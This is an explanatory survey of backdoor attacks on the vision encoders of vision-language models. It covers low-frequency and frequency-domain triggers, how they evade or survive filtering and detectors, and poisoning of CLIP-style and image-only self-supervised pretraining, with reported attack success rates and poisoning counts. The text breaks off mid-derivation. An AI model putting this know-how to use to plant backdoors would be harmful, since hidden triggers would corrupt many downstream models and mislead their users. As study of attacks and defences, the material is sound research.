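# Low-frequency backdoors planted in the self-supervised pretraining of vision-language models

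## Vision-language models, pretraining and backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. Most contain a vision encoder, which turns an image into a set of vectors (its features), and VLM developers often take this encoder ready-made from another organisation. An attacker who corrupts the encoder or its training data may therefore plant a backdoor in every VLM later built on it.

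Triggers range from small printed patches to faint noise. A low-frequency trigger is a change in brightness or colour that varies slowly across the image, as a soft shadow does. The attack examined here plants a backdoor with such a trigger during the encoder's pretraining, or shortly before someone shares the encoder. It works only if the backdoor survives the further training that makes the encoder part of a finished VLM.

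### The parts of a VLM and the order of training

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model of this kind with about 30 billion parameters, or weights. Its encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes features for each patch. The projector, a small module, converts these features into tokens, the units a language model processes. It merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens. The language model receives these image tokens along with the tokens of the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

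The encoder accounts for about 1.8 billion of the parameters and the language model for most of the rest. The language model receives only those 256 vectors, not the pixels, so an attacker who controls the encoder can change what a VLM reports about an image without modifying the language model.

Developers usually pretrain the encoder on images and the language model on text, in separate projects, and join them afterwards through a new projector. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one example. The Qwen team started from SigLIP 2, an encoder that Google had already pretrained, and trained it further on images of varying resolution. Next they trained the projector on about 67 billion tokens of captions, scanned text and similar material, while keeping the weights of the other two parts fixed. Then they trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion tokens, plus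 another 100 billion with very long inputs. After that, they did instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions, images and good answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

### Three kinds of self-supervised pretraining

Labeling hundreds of millions of images by hand is impractical, so developers pretrain encoders with self-supervised methods, which need no human labels. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts these methods into three families.

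Contrastive learning on images alone makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring. Training pulls the feature vectors of the two copies together and pushes those of different pictures apart, so the encoder learns to disregard the alterations and keep whatever identifies the content. According to a review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, some related methods, such as BYOL, do not push different pictures apart and instead use two unequal networks to prevent all pictures from ending up with the same vector.

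Contrastive learning on image-caption pairs replaces the second copy with the text that accompanied the picture. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known example, learned from more than 400 million such pairs. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

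$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. If the encoders give every pair the same similarity, each candidate has a probability of $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$. As matching pairs become more similar than mismatched ones, the loss falls towards zero.

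CLIP's loss falls when the encoder places an image close to its own caption and far from the captions of other images, whether or not the caption is true. If an attacker pairs a set of altered images with a false description, training therefore pulls those images towards it just as it would towards a correct one.

The remaining family, masked reconstruction, hides a large part of each image and trains the network to fill in the missing patches from the visible ones. It uses no comparisons between inputs. The loss measures how far the filled-in patches are from the originals. To fill them in well, the encoder has to learn how objects, textures and lighting usually continue.

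CLIP's loss acts on one short summary vector per image, often of 512 numbers. Liu and Zhang point out that a VLM instead reads the encoder's internal features, which can run to more than 40,000 numbers per image. A backdoor that moves the summary vector to a chosen place therefore does not necessarily move the internal features in a way the attacker can predict.

Most VLMs use encoders pretrained with captions. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared two encoders of 300 million parameters each, the language-aligned Perception Encoder and the image-only DINOv3, and concluded that alignment with language remains a prerequisite for training a VLM efficiently. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked a masked-reconstruction encoder with three billion parameters slightly below a far smaller encoder from the CLIP family, with averages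 of 36.1 and 36.9 over eleven benchmarks. The two were paired with different language models, so by itself the gap is only weak evidence for language alignment. Because caption-pretrained encoders are so common, a backdoor in one could reach far more VLMs than a backdoor in an image-only encoder.

### Frozen, retrained and missing encoders

If a developer freezes a backdoored encoder when building a VLM, the backdoor enters the VLM with its weights unchanged. Training the encoder further changes those weights, which may or may not weaken the backdoor. Current VLMs differ in whether they freeze the encoder.

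Meta kept the encoder of Muse Glimmer frozen throughout training. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for most of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family, with a frozen encoder of 150 million parameters in the two smallest models and one of 550 million in the two largest. Liu and Zhang note that two older, widely used VLMs, LLaVA and MiniGPT, also froze their encoders, and they give the usual reason, that developers fear degrading an expensive component.

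*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* instead describes training all parts of the model jointly, and the model's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, was trained similarly. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was first pretrained in the style of CLIP, then trained together with the projector and the language model. The Korean model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) uses the same encoder and leaves it unfrozen so that it can learn from images and text specific to Korea. More than one company can thus train a shared encoder.

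Research has not settled which practice works better. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence for VLMs as mixed, but reports that further training Gemma 4's vision encoder greatly improved its model, which outputs vectors for search and comparison rather than text.

Some recent models don't use a separately pretrained encoder. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an encoder of about 0.4 billion parameters that is trained from random weights together with the language model, according to the model card for *MoonViT-V2*. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder and instead maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix with 35 million parameters.

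Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared these designs in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They trained every model from scratch on the same data and counted the encoder's pretraining towards the computing budget. An encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model matched a separately pretrained one. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images (39.0 against 44.4 per cent in one comparison) and needed about three times the computing power to catch up. Brown and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder and then gave the successor, Inkling 2 Small, an encoder of 292 million parameters.

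These experiments used language models of at most 6.4 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest systems. If developers did adopt this approach, an attacker could no longer reach a VLM by tampering with a shared encoder, but could still poison images and captions in the joint training data. Most VLMs still use separately pretrained encoders.

### What a backdoor does and how researchers measure it

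Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, write the attacker's aim as a condition on the backdoored model $F^{*}$, which takes an image and a question $q$. Let $F_0$ be the same model before the attack, $x$ an ordinary image, $T(x)$ that image with the trigger added, and $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants:

$$
F^{*}(x, q) \approx F_0(x, q), \qquad F^{*}(T(x), q) \approx \tilde{y}
$$

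Suppose the attacker's target phrase is "bad model with backdoor injection", which Liu and Zhang quote from an earlier attack on VLMs. When a user asks for a caption of a dog photograph, the model answers that a dog is running across a lawn. When the attacker adds the trigger, a faint brightness gradient, to the same photograph and asks again, the caption contains the target phrase.

Researchers measure a backdoor attack by its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean performance. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. If the attacker's phrase appears in the captions of 960 out of 1,000 triggered photographs, the ASR is 96 per cent. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, for example its score on a standard captioning test, and researchers compare it with the score of the same model without the backdoor. An attack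 needs both a high ASR and good clean performance, because a model that attached the phrase to every caption would have a perfect ASR, but users would quickly notice the backdoor.

An ASR depends on what the researchers count as success. A fixed target phrase is easy to search for, but when an attack aims to make the model describe a different scene, a person or another model has to judge whether the description fits the attacker's target. The ASR also needs a baseline, because a model with no backdoor sometimes produces the target by chance. This almost never happens with a bizarre phrase, but if the target is "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a clean model might produce it 50 per cent of the time.

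### Three attackers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor attacker needs access during training to plant the backdoor and during use to present the trigger. Access during use is often easy to get, since anyone can upload an image. Attackers differ mainly in what they control during training.

An attacker who controls some of the pretraining data can only insert or alter examples. NIST calls this data poisoning, and the share of altered examples is the poisoning rate. Encoders learn from images and captions that developers collect from the web in bulk, so an attacker may only have to publish material and wait for it to be collected. *CBV* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a poisoned dataset in a public repository without knowing the victim's architecture, weights or training procedure, though its target is the training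 data of a whole VLM. Because someone else runs the training, the attacker cannot check or correct the result.

Controlling a released encoder gives an attacker much more precise influence. The attacker downloads a clean pretrained encoder, retrains it briefly with a custom loss and publishes the altered copy. NIST classes this as model poisoning. Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, works this way and requires no knowledge of the VLMs that will use the encoder. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a single compromised encoder carries its backdoor into all the tasks that depend on it. The attacker's difficulty is as much social as technical, because a developer has to choose the altered copy over the original. An attacker can get round this by publishing a complete VLM that contains the altered encoder.

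Other attackers control the tuning after pretraining. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) considers a company that sells fine-tuning and runs the whole process out of its customers' sight. With the encoder frozen, the backdoor lies in the projector and the language model. For example, Prodhan and colleagues plant their frequency-based trigger by training only the projector. Liu and Zhang note that backdoors from poisoned instruction tuning do not transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, because they depend on the weights of the whole model.

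Published experiments test each step from poisoned pretraining to finished VLM separately. No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to plant a deliberately low-frequency trigger in pretraining and then measure its effect after instruction tuning.

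## What makes a trigger low-frequency, and why it resembles a natural image

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a wave of brightness with 2 cycles from left to right repeats every 112 pixels and looks like uneven lighting. A wave with 56 cycles repeats every 4 pixels and looks like fine stripes. Low-frequency triggers consist of long waves, like the one with 2 cycles.

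### Splitting an image into waves

Any digital image equals a sum of waves of different frequencies, directions and strengths, and the discrete Fourier transform finds them. For a grey image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and brightness $x(p,q)$ at row $p$ and column $q$, it computes

$$
F(u,v)=\sum_{p=0}^{H-1}\sum_{q=0}^{W-1}x(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{up}{H}+\frac{vq}{W}\right)}
$$

Here $u$ is the number of cycles from top to bottom and $v$ the number from left to right. Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its size is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the wave's phase, which determines where the crests lie. The amplitudes together form the amplitude spectrum, and the phases form the phase spectrum. The value at $u=v=0$ gives the average brightness. The highest-frequency wave that a 224-pixel row can hold has 112 cycles, with bright and dark pixels alternating.

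The inverse transform recovers the original image exactly from its amplitude and phase spectra. An attacker can therefore change a few waves and convert the result back to pixels, which spreads the change thinly over the whole image. Phase largely determines where outlines fall, so an attacker who wants objects to stay recognisable may change only the amplitudes. Prodhan and colleagues do this by mixing their trigger into an image's amplitude spectrum.

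The discrete cosine transform also splits an image into frequencies, but it uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers. The cosine with index $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the image. Researchers usually draw the coefficients as a square heatmap, with the lowest frequencies at the top left and the highest at the bottom right. The transform puts most of a photograph's content into a few low-frequency coefficients, and JPEG compression saves space by storing the others less precisely. CTRL, an attack on self-supervised pretraining, plants its trigger in cosine coefficients.

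### The 1/f rule

In most photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency $f$, so power, the square of amplitude, falls roughly as $1/f^2$. Vision scientists have known this pattern since the 1980s, and *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes it as a general trend from which individual images depart somewhat. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a power exponent close to −2 for the average spectrum of 12,000 patches cut at random from natural photographs.

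The exponent depends on what the photograph shows. According to *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí’s naturalistic design principles*, amplitude fell with an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.14 in photographs of natural scenes and 1.55 ± 0.18 in photographs of contemporary buildings, so the buildings had relatively less fine detail.

The rule holds because colour usually changes gradually within a surface, and abrupt edges take up little of the picture. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) reviews one explanation, which models a photograph as a collage of unrelated objects whose sizes follow a power law. Such a collage has similar statistics at every scale, so zooming in or out doesn't change the spectrum's shape.

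A worked example shows what this means for a trigger. Take a photograph 224 pixels wide, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and add a horizontal wave of $k$ cycles with an amplitude of 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps in which a computer stores brightness. The average squared change of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude, so

$$
\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}(8/255)^2}\approx 33\ \text{dB}
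$$

PSNR measures in decibels how close an altered image is to the original, and a higher value means a closer match. The frequency $k$ does not appear in the formula. Now blur the image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If the filter's width (its standard deviation) is $\sigma$ pixels, the share of the wave's amplitude that remains is

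$$
e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2(k/224)^2}
$$

For $\sigma=2$, the two waves fare very differently:

| | 2 cycles per image | 56 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one cycle | 112 pixels | 4 pixels |
| PSNR | 33 dB | 33 dB |
| Largest step between neighbouring pixels | about 0.4 of 255 levels | 8 of 255 levels |
| Amplitude left after the blur | 99% | 0.7% |
| Photograph's own amplitude under the 1/f rule | 28 | 1 |

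The blur reduces the 56-cycle wave's amplitude to about 0.06 of a brightness level, so rounding each pixel to a whole level mostly erases it. The blur barely changes the 2-cycle wave.

The last row shows why the smooth wave is hard to notice. The photograph already contains 28 times as much amplitude at 2 cycles as at 56, so the same addition makes a much smaller proportional change at 2 cycles. With the exponents measured for natural scenes, the ratio ranges from about 18 to 46, and for a typical contemporary building it is about 175. But the rule describes whole images on average, so a slow wave across a clear sky or a white wall could still be visible, because nothing there masks it.

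### The traces that earlier triggers leave

For several years, designers of backdoor attacks judged their triggers mainly by how the altered pictures looked. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) instead compared average heatmaps of the cosine coefficients of clean images with those of images carrying eight published triggers. These included a small white square, a watermark, a faintly blended cartoon, nearly invisible noise and a facial feature drawn by an image generator. The clean heatmaps faded smoothly from the low frequencies at the top left, as the 1/f rule predicts. All eight triggers added strong high-frequency components.

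Zeng and colleagues trace these high-frequency components to several causes. A small patch has sharp borders, which take many high-frequency waves to describe. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, which also raises the high frequencies. Image generators add similar components when they enlarge a small internal representation into a full picture. The cosine transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so adding a trigger to a photograph adds the trigger's whole spectrum, even when a person cannot see the pattern.

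They then built a detector without using any of these triggers. They altered clean images with random rectangles, noise, shadows and blends, and trained a network to tell altered images from clean ones by their cosine coefficients. It caught 98.5 per cent of triggered images on average across the datasets CIFAR-10 (small photographs of everyday objects), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and PubFig (celebrity faces). A similar network that used pixels instead caught between 0 and 72 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger.

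The detector also flagged some clean images. Half of the test images were clean, so the reported accuracies imply false-alarm rates of about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 12 per cent on GTSRB. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 still caught nearly every triggered traffic sign, but it wrongly flagged about 63 per cent of the clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered versions removed most of these false alarms, though detection of the blended trigger fell to 46 per cent.

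Zeng and colleagues found this weakness in existing triggers and then designed one without it. They start with a blank pattern and a classifier trained on clean data. For each image, they compute the small change that would push the classifier towards a target class, remove the high frequencies from that change with a low-pass filter, and add the rest to the pattern. They repeat this until the pattern alone misleads the classifier often enough. The heatmap of the resulting trigger resembles that of a natural image.

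They poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with this smooth trigger and trained a small network on it. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.25 per cent, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.50 to 84.54 per cent. Triggers made by passing ordinary patches and pictures through a low-pass filter worked less well. Five of these averaged an ASR of 75.54 per cent, and clean accuracy dropped to 76.29 per cent.

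The original detector relied on high-frequency traces that the smooth trigger lacks, so Zeng and colleagues retrained it. When trained on examples of one crudely filtered trigger, it learned to recognise only that trigger. Training on examples of the optimised smooth trigger worked better. The detector classified images with and without that trigger with 82.49 per cent accuracy and caught 89.37 per cent of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. Using it to reject images reduced the ASR of the strongest smooth trigger to 19.72 per cent. Smooth triggers therefore evade a defence that checks only for high frequencies, but a defender who expects them can recover much of the lost protection.

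### Stripes, cosine coefficients and filters

Smooth triggers existed before this analysis. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) sought to poison training data without using false labels, which a person checking the data can spot. They added a smooth pattern only to images already in the target class, so that the network would learn to associate the pattern with that class. The method is now called SIG.

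For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the pattern was a ramp that brightens steadily from left to right. Digits stand on an almost uniform dark background, so the network can pick out a slight slope that a person hardly sees. The same ramp failed on traffic signs, whose varied textures drowned it out. There Barni and colleagues used vertical stripes instead, following

$$
v(p,q)=\Delta\sin\left(\frac{2\pi q f}{W}\right)
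$$

with $f=6$ cycles across the image and a strength $\Delta$ of 20 brightness levels. By the formula in the worked example, a wave that strong gives a PSNR of about 25 dB, and the authors call it almost, though not perfectly, invisible.

These stripes are smoother in larger images. Six cycles across a 32-pixel traffic sign repeat about every 5 pixels, and a blur of width 2 would largely erase them. Across a 224-pixel photograph, each cycle would span about 37 pixels. It is therefore hard to tell whether a low-frequency trigger will survive blurring without knowing the image size.

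SIG needs many altered images because the network can already recognise the target class without the pattern. On MNIST, success fell quickly when fewer than 20 per cent of the target-class images carried the ramp. With 30 per cent of the images of the digit 4 altered, increasing the ramp's strength at test time from 30 to 80 levels raised the ASR from 67 to 90 per cent. The published rates for traffic signs overstate the general result because they average only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

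Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, searched for a much fainter pattern. Their attack, LFBA, changes just three cosine coefficients, all from the lowest-frequency 18.3 per cent of the spectrum. Because the attacker does not know the victim's network, the search uses a partly trained substitute. The search, which uses simulated annealing, tries different coefficients and sizes of change, and keeps those that fool the substitute while altering the spectrum as little as possible. The altered images have a PSNR of 43 to 46 dB, against roughly 25 dB for SIG in the same comparison.

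Qiao and colleagues also tested whether low frequencies help a trigger survive image processing. They ran the same search over the whole spectrum and compared the two triggers on CIFAR-10. Before any processing, both had an ASR above 99 per cent. After a mild blur over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, the low-frequency trigger still worked 98.52 per cent of the time and the full-spectrum one 7.81 per cent. With JPEG compression at quality 50 instead, the rates were 75.93 and 8.54 per cent. The blur also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from about 93 to 72 per cent, so it is a poor defence against the low-frequency trigger.

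*Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses low-pass filtering as the trigger. The attack applies the Fourier transform to an image, sets every frequency beyond a chosen radius to zero, and converts the image back. This removes a little fine detail and adds nothing to the image. For CIFAR-10, the attack kept frequencies up to a radius of 12 out of a maximum of 16.

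Despite the title, this trigger lies in the high frequencies, because the altered picture differs from the original only in the fine detail that the filter removed. It also behaves differently from an added wave. Liu and colleagues found that filtering at a nearby radius also set off the backdoor, which suggests that ordinary blurring might do so by accident. They therefore added a "precision mode", in which the network also trains on images filtered at neighbouring radii, with their correct labels. This largely confined the backdoor to the chosen radius but slightly lowered its ASR.

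The table summarises the tests. In each case, the victim was an image classifier, which assigns one label from a fixed list.

| Trigger | Images | Share of training images altered | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, Barni and colleagues | MNIST | 20–40% of the target class, labels kept | 23–91% at training strength |
| Stripes, Barni and colleagues | 16 classes of GTSRB | 20% of the target class, labels kept | 26–93%, depending on the sign and the strength |
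| Optimised smooth pattern, Zeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10%, labels changed | 97% |
| Three cosine coefficients, Qiao and colleagues | MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, CelebA faces | 5%, labels changed | 99.7–99.97% |
| Low-pass filter, Liu and colleagues | MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10, CelebA faces | 1%, labels changed | 97–99.8% |

These images are 28 to 64 pixels across, far smaller than a VLM's inputs. The networks also learned from labels, which self-supervised pretraining does not use. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, came closer to the pretraining setting. They set coefficients to fixed values at frequencies that common filters change little, and attacked both ordinary classifiers and encoders pretrained by contrastive learning on images alone. They report an ASR above 90 per cent on all tasks, but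 they evaluated the encoders by classification and did not build a VLM.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

Papers on frequency triggers sometimes argue that networks learn low frequencies first, but this claim comes from research on response frequency, which is how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Frequency Principle* that networks tend to fit the smooth parts of a function before its rapid variations. For example, a network learning $y=\sin(x)+\sin(2x)$ first produces something close to $\sin(x)$ and adds the faster term later. Xu and colleagues state explicitly that response frequency is not the frequency of an image.

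The principle gives no clear reason to expect a model to learn a smooth trigger sooner. For a faint pattern to change a model's answer, the output must change sharply over a small distance in the space of possible images, and such a function has a high response frequency. The waves of 2 and 56 cycles in the worked example have the same amplitude and move a photograph the same distance, so neither has an advantage in this respect.

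Whether networks learn the smooth parts of images first is a separate question that depends on the data. According to *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024), researchers widely confuse the two meanings of "frequency". A network may first learn any image frequency that is useful in the dataset, but low frequencies dominate most real datasets and so are probably learned first.

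In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured which image frequencies trained networks rely on. They removed narrow bands of cosine coefficients from test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. On tasks that depend on texture, such as classifying tissue slides and fabrics, the networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though the higher ones were more informative. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the networks relied on frequencies more evenly, and removing the lowest ones raised accuracy by only 0.6 per cent.

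Fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70 per cent, so these networks were sensitive to gradual changes in brightness even without a backdoor. Şirin and colleagues tested CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 with frozen weights and a newly trained final layer, and found that large pretrained models can have the same weakness. The study shows that such encoders can depend on the frequencies a smooth trigger would use, but it included no backdoors, so it does not show that they would learn such a trigger.

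### The cost of looking natural

A trigger that blends into the statistics of photographs may be harder for a network to learn. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, make this argument mathematically for attacks that leave labels unchanged. They ask which fixed pattern best separates triggered images from clean ones, and score a pattern $\delta$ added with strength $\alpha$ as

$$
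S(\delta)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta
$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural images, which records how strongly pixels vary and vary together. Because the formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, a change counts for more when it lies in a direction in which photographs seldom differ. Photographs differ a great deal in their slow gradients and little in their fine alternations. If image statistics are the same at every position, the variation along each wave is proportional to its power, which falls as $1/f^2$. The 56-cycle wave from the worked example then scores $28^2=784$ times as high as the 2-cycle wave, although both have the same PSNR.

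Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, rather than estimating $\Sigma$ from data. They prove that, under this assumption, the best pattern is a checkerboard that switches between brighter and darker at every pixel. They altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by at most 10 brightness levels and obtained an ASR of 95.72 per cent. With the same number of images and limit on strength, SIG's stripes reached 0.36 per cent and a coarser checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks 33.93 per cent.

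The theory only roughly predicts what a network learns. It assigns equal scores to horizontal and vertical stripes one pixel wide, but their success rates were 58 and 84 per cent respectively. Random noise, which is also rich in high frequencies, reached less than 1 per cent. The amount of poisoned data matters at least as much as the pattern. When Qiao and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the training images in their comparison, SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.98 per cent.

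Other results also suggest that a smooth pattern is easier to learn when it stands out from the data. The ramp in Barni and colleagues' experiments worked on the plain background of handwritten digits but failed on textured traffic signs. Zeng and colleagues' crudely filtered triggers needed more training than their optimised one, which reached about 95 per cent ASR within a single pass over the data. The optimised trigger also had two advantages unrelated to smoothness. It was shaped using a trained classifier to resemble the target class, and the poisoned images carried changed labels. An attacker can thus make up for a smooth trigger's weak signal with optimisation or more poisoned data.

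The checkerboard has the opposite weakness, because blurring removes it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a blur over 3-by-3 blocks cut its ASR to nearly zero on CIFAR-10 and to 10 to 13 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then switched to the 2-by-2 blocks and poisoned more images, 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10. The ASR after blurring rose to between 51 and 71 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to about 55 per cent on the ImageNet subset. They describe this as a trade-off between how separable a trigger is from natural images and how well it withstands processing. Because they changed the pattern and the number of poisoned images together, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the coarser pattern.

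Even the 2-by-2 pattern repeats every 4 pixels, like the 56-cycle wave, so the experiment covers only fine patterns. A trigger that stands out statistically can still escape detection. On CIFAR-10, FREAK, a detector designed for high-frequency backdoors, caught 49 per cent of the images with the original checkerboard and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of clean ones.

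## Poisoning the data used for self-supervised pretraining

Most of the smooth triggers described so far were tested on networks trained with labels, so the attacker only had to link a pattern to a label. Self-supervised pretraining has no labels, but its loss pulls certain vectors together, and an attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning examples to influence which ones. With image-caption pairs, the attacker uses a false caption in place of a false label. With images alone, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of the target class and relies on training to associate the two.

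### False captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to attack CLIP-style pretraining in this way. To make the encoder treat every triggered image as a picture of a chosen target, such as basketball, they searched the training data for captions containing the target word, pasted a small checkerboard patch onto unrelated images, and paired each image with one of those captions. CLIP's loss pulls each altered image's embedding towards that of its false caption. The images share only the patch, so the encoder can most easily lower the loss on all of them by learning to place any image with the patch near basketball captions.

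CLIP trains its image and text encoders together, which complicates the attack. The loss falls just as much if the text encoder moves the caption's embedding towards the image's, which would leave the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because changing the image encoder's response to one patch is simpler than moving every caption's embedding.

They trained an open-source version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. The trigger was a patch that covered less than 1 per cent of the picture. They then tested zero-shot classification, which compares an image's vector with the vectors of captions for each possible class. With 300 altered image-caption pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, the attack success rate was about 50 per cent, and accuracy on clean images did not fall significantly. Two different photographs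 that both carried the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary photographs.

Making the model misclassify one particular image, without any trigger, took far less poisoned data. Three altered pairs out of 3 million succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The table converts these and other published rates into numbers of altered pairs for Conceptual Captions and for the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP.

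| Share of examples altered | Use | Out of 3 million | Out of 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | One chosen image, no trigger | 3 | 400 |
| 0.01% | Patch backdoor, about 50% ASR | 300 | 40,000 |
| 0.05% | Patch backdoor, highest rate tested | 1,500 | 200,000 |
| 1% | Usual rate in attacks on images alone | 30,000 | 4 million |

The last column is an extrapolation, since Carlini and Terzis trained on at most 15 million pairs. It may overstate how many altered pairs an attacker needs. With 300 altered pairs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it began to weaken only above a million. If the number of altered pairs matters more than their share, a few hundred might be enough even among 400 million, but we can't conclude that from an experiment that stops at 3 million. Model size also mattered. A network with 1 million parameters never learned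 the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

Later work poisons similar numbers of images. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defence, planted its test backdoors by altering 1,500 images in the same 3-million-pair dataset. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a variant in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target, and leaves the captions unchanged. The captions still match the images, so the poisoned pairs are harder for data filters to catch.

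A backdoor in zero-shot classification does not always carry over to other uses of the encoder. Carlini and Terzis also trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and found that the zero-shot model could be vulnerable when this classifier was not. A VLM also has a newly trained projector on top of the encoder, and poisoning may change the internal features that the projector takes as input much less than it changes the summary vector. The 50 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the ASR in a VLM.

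### Images without captions

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) showed that an attacker with no captions to falsify can still plant a backdoor by pasting a patch onto unlabelled pictures of the target class. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered copies, or views, of the same picture. If one view shows the patch and the other shows the object, the encoder learns to associate the two. Masked reconstruction does not compare views, so this mechanism does not directly apply to it.

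Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the process with a simplified model. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of a target-class image and $f(r)$ the vector of the trigger. Assume that the vector of the triggered image is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. Marking the second view with a plus sign, the similarity between the two views is

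$$
(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]
$$

Training increases this sum. The first part compares the image with itself, and the middle part compares the trigger with itself. The part in square brackets compares the image with the trigger, and it grows only if the encoder moves the trigger's vector towards that of the target class. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of something else, the trigger moves that picture's vector towards the target class too.

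The middle part can be large only if the encoder represents the trigger similarly in both views, so the trigger has to survive augmentation (the random cropping, recolouring and blurring that produces the views).

Under these assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity between a triggered image of another class and a target-class image is at least

$$
\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}
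$$

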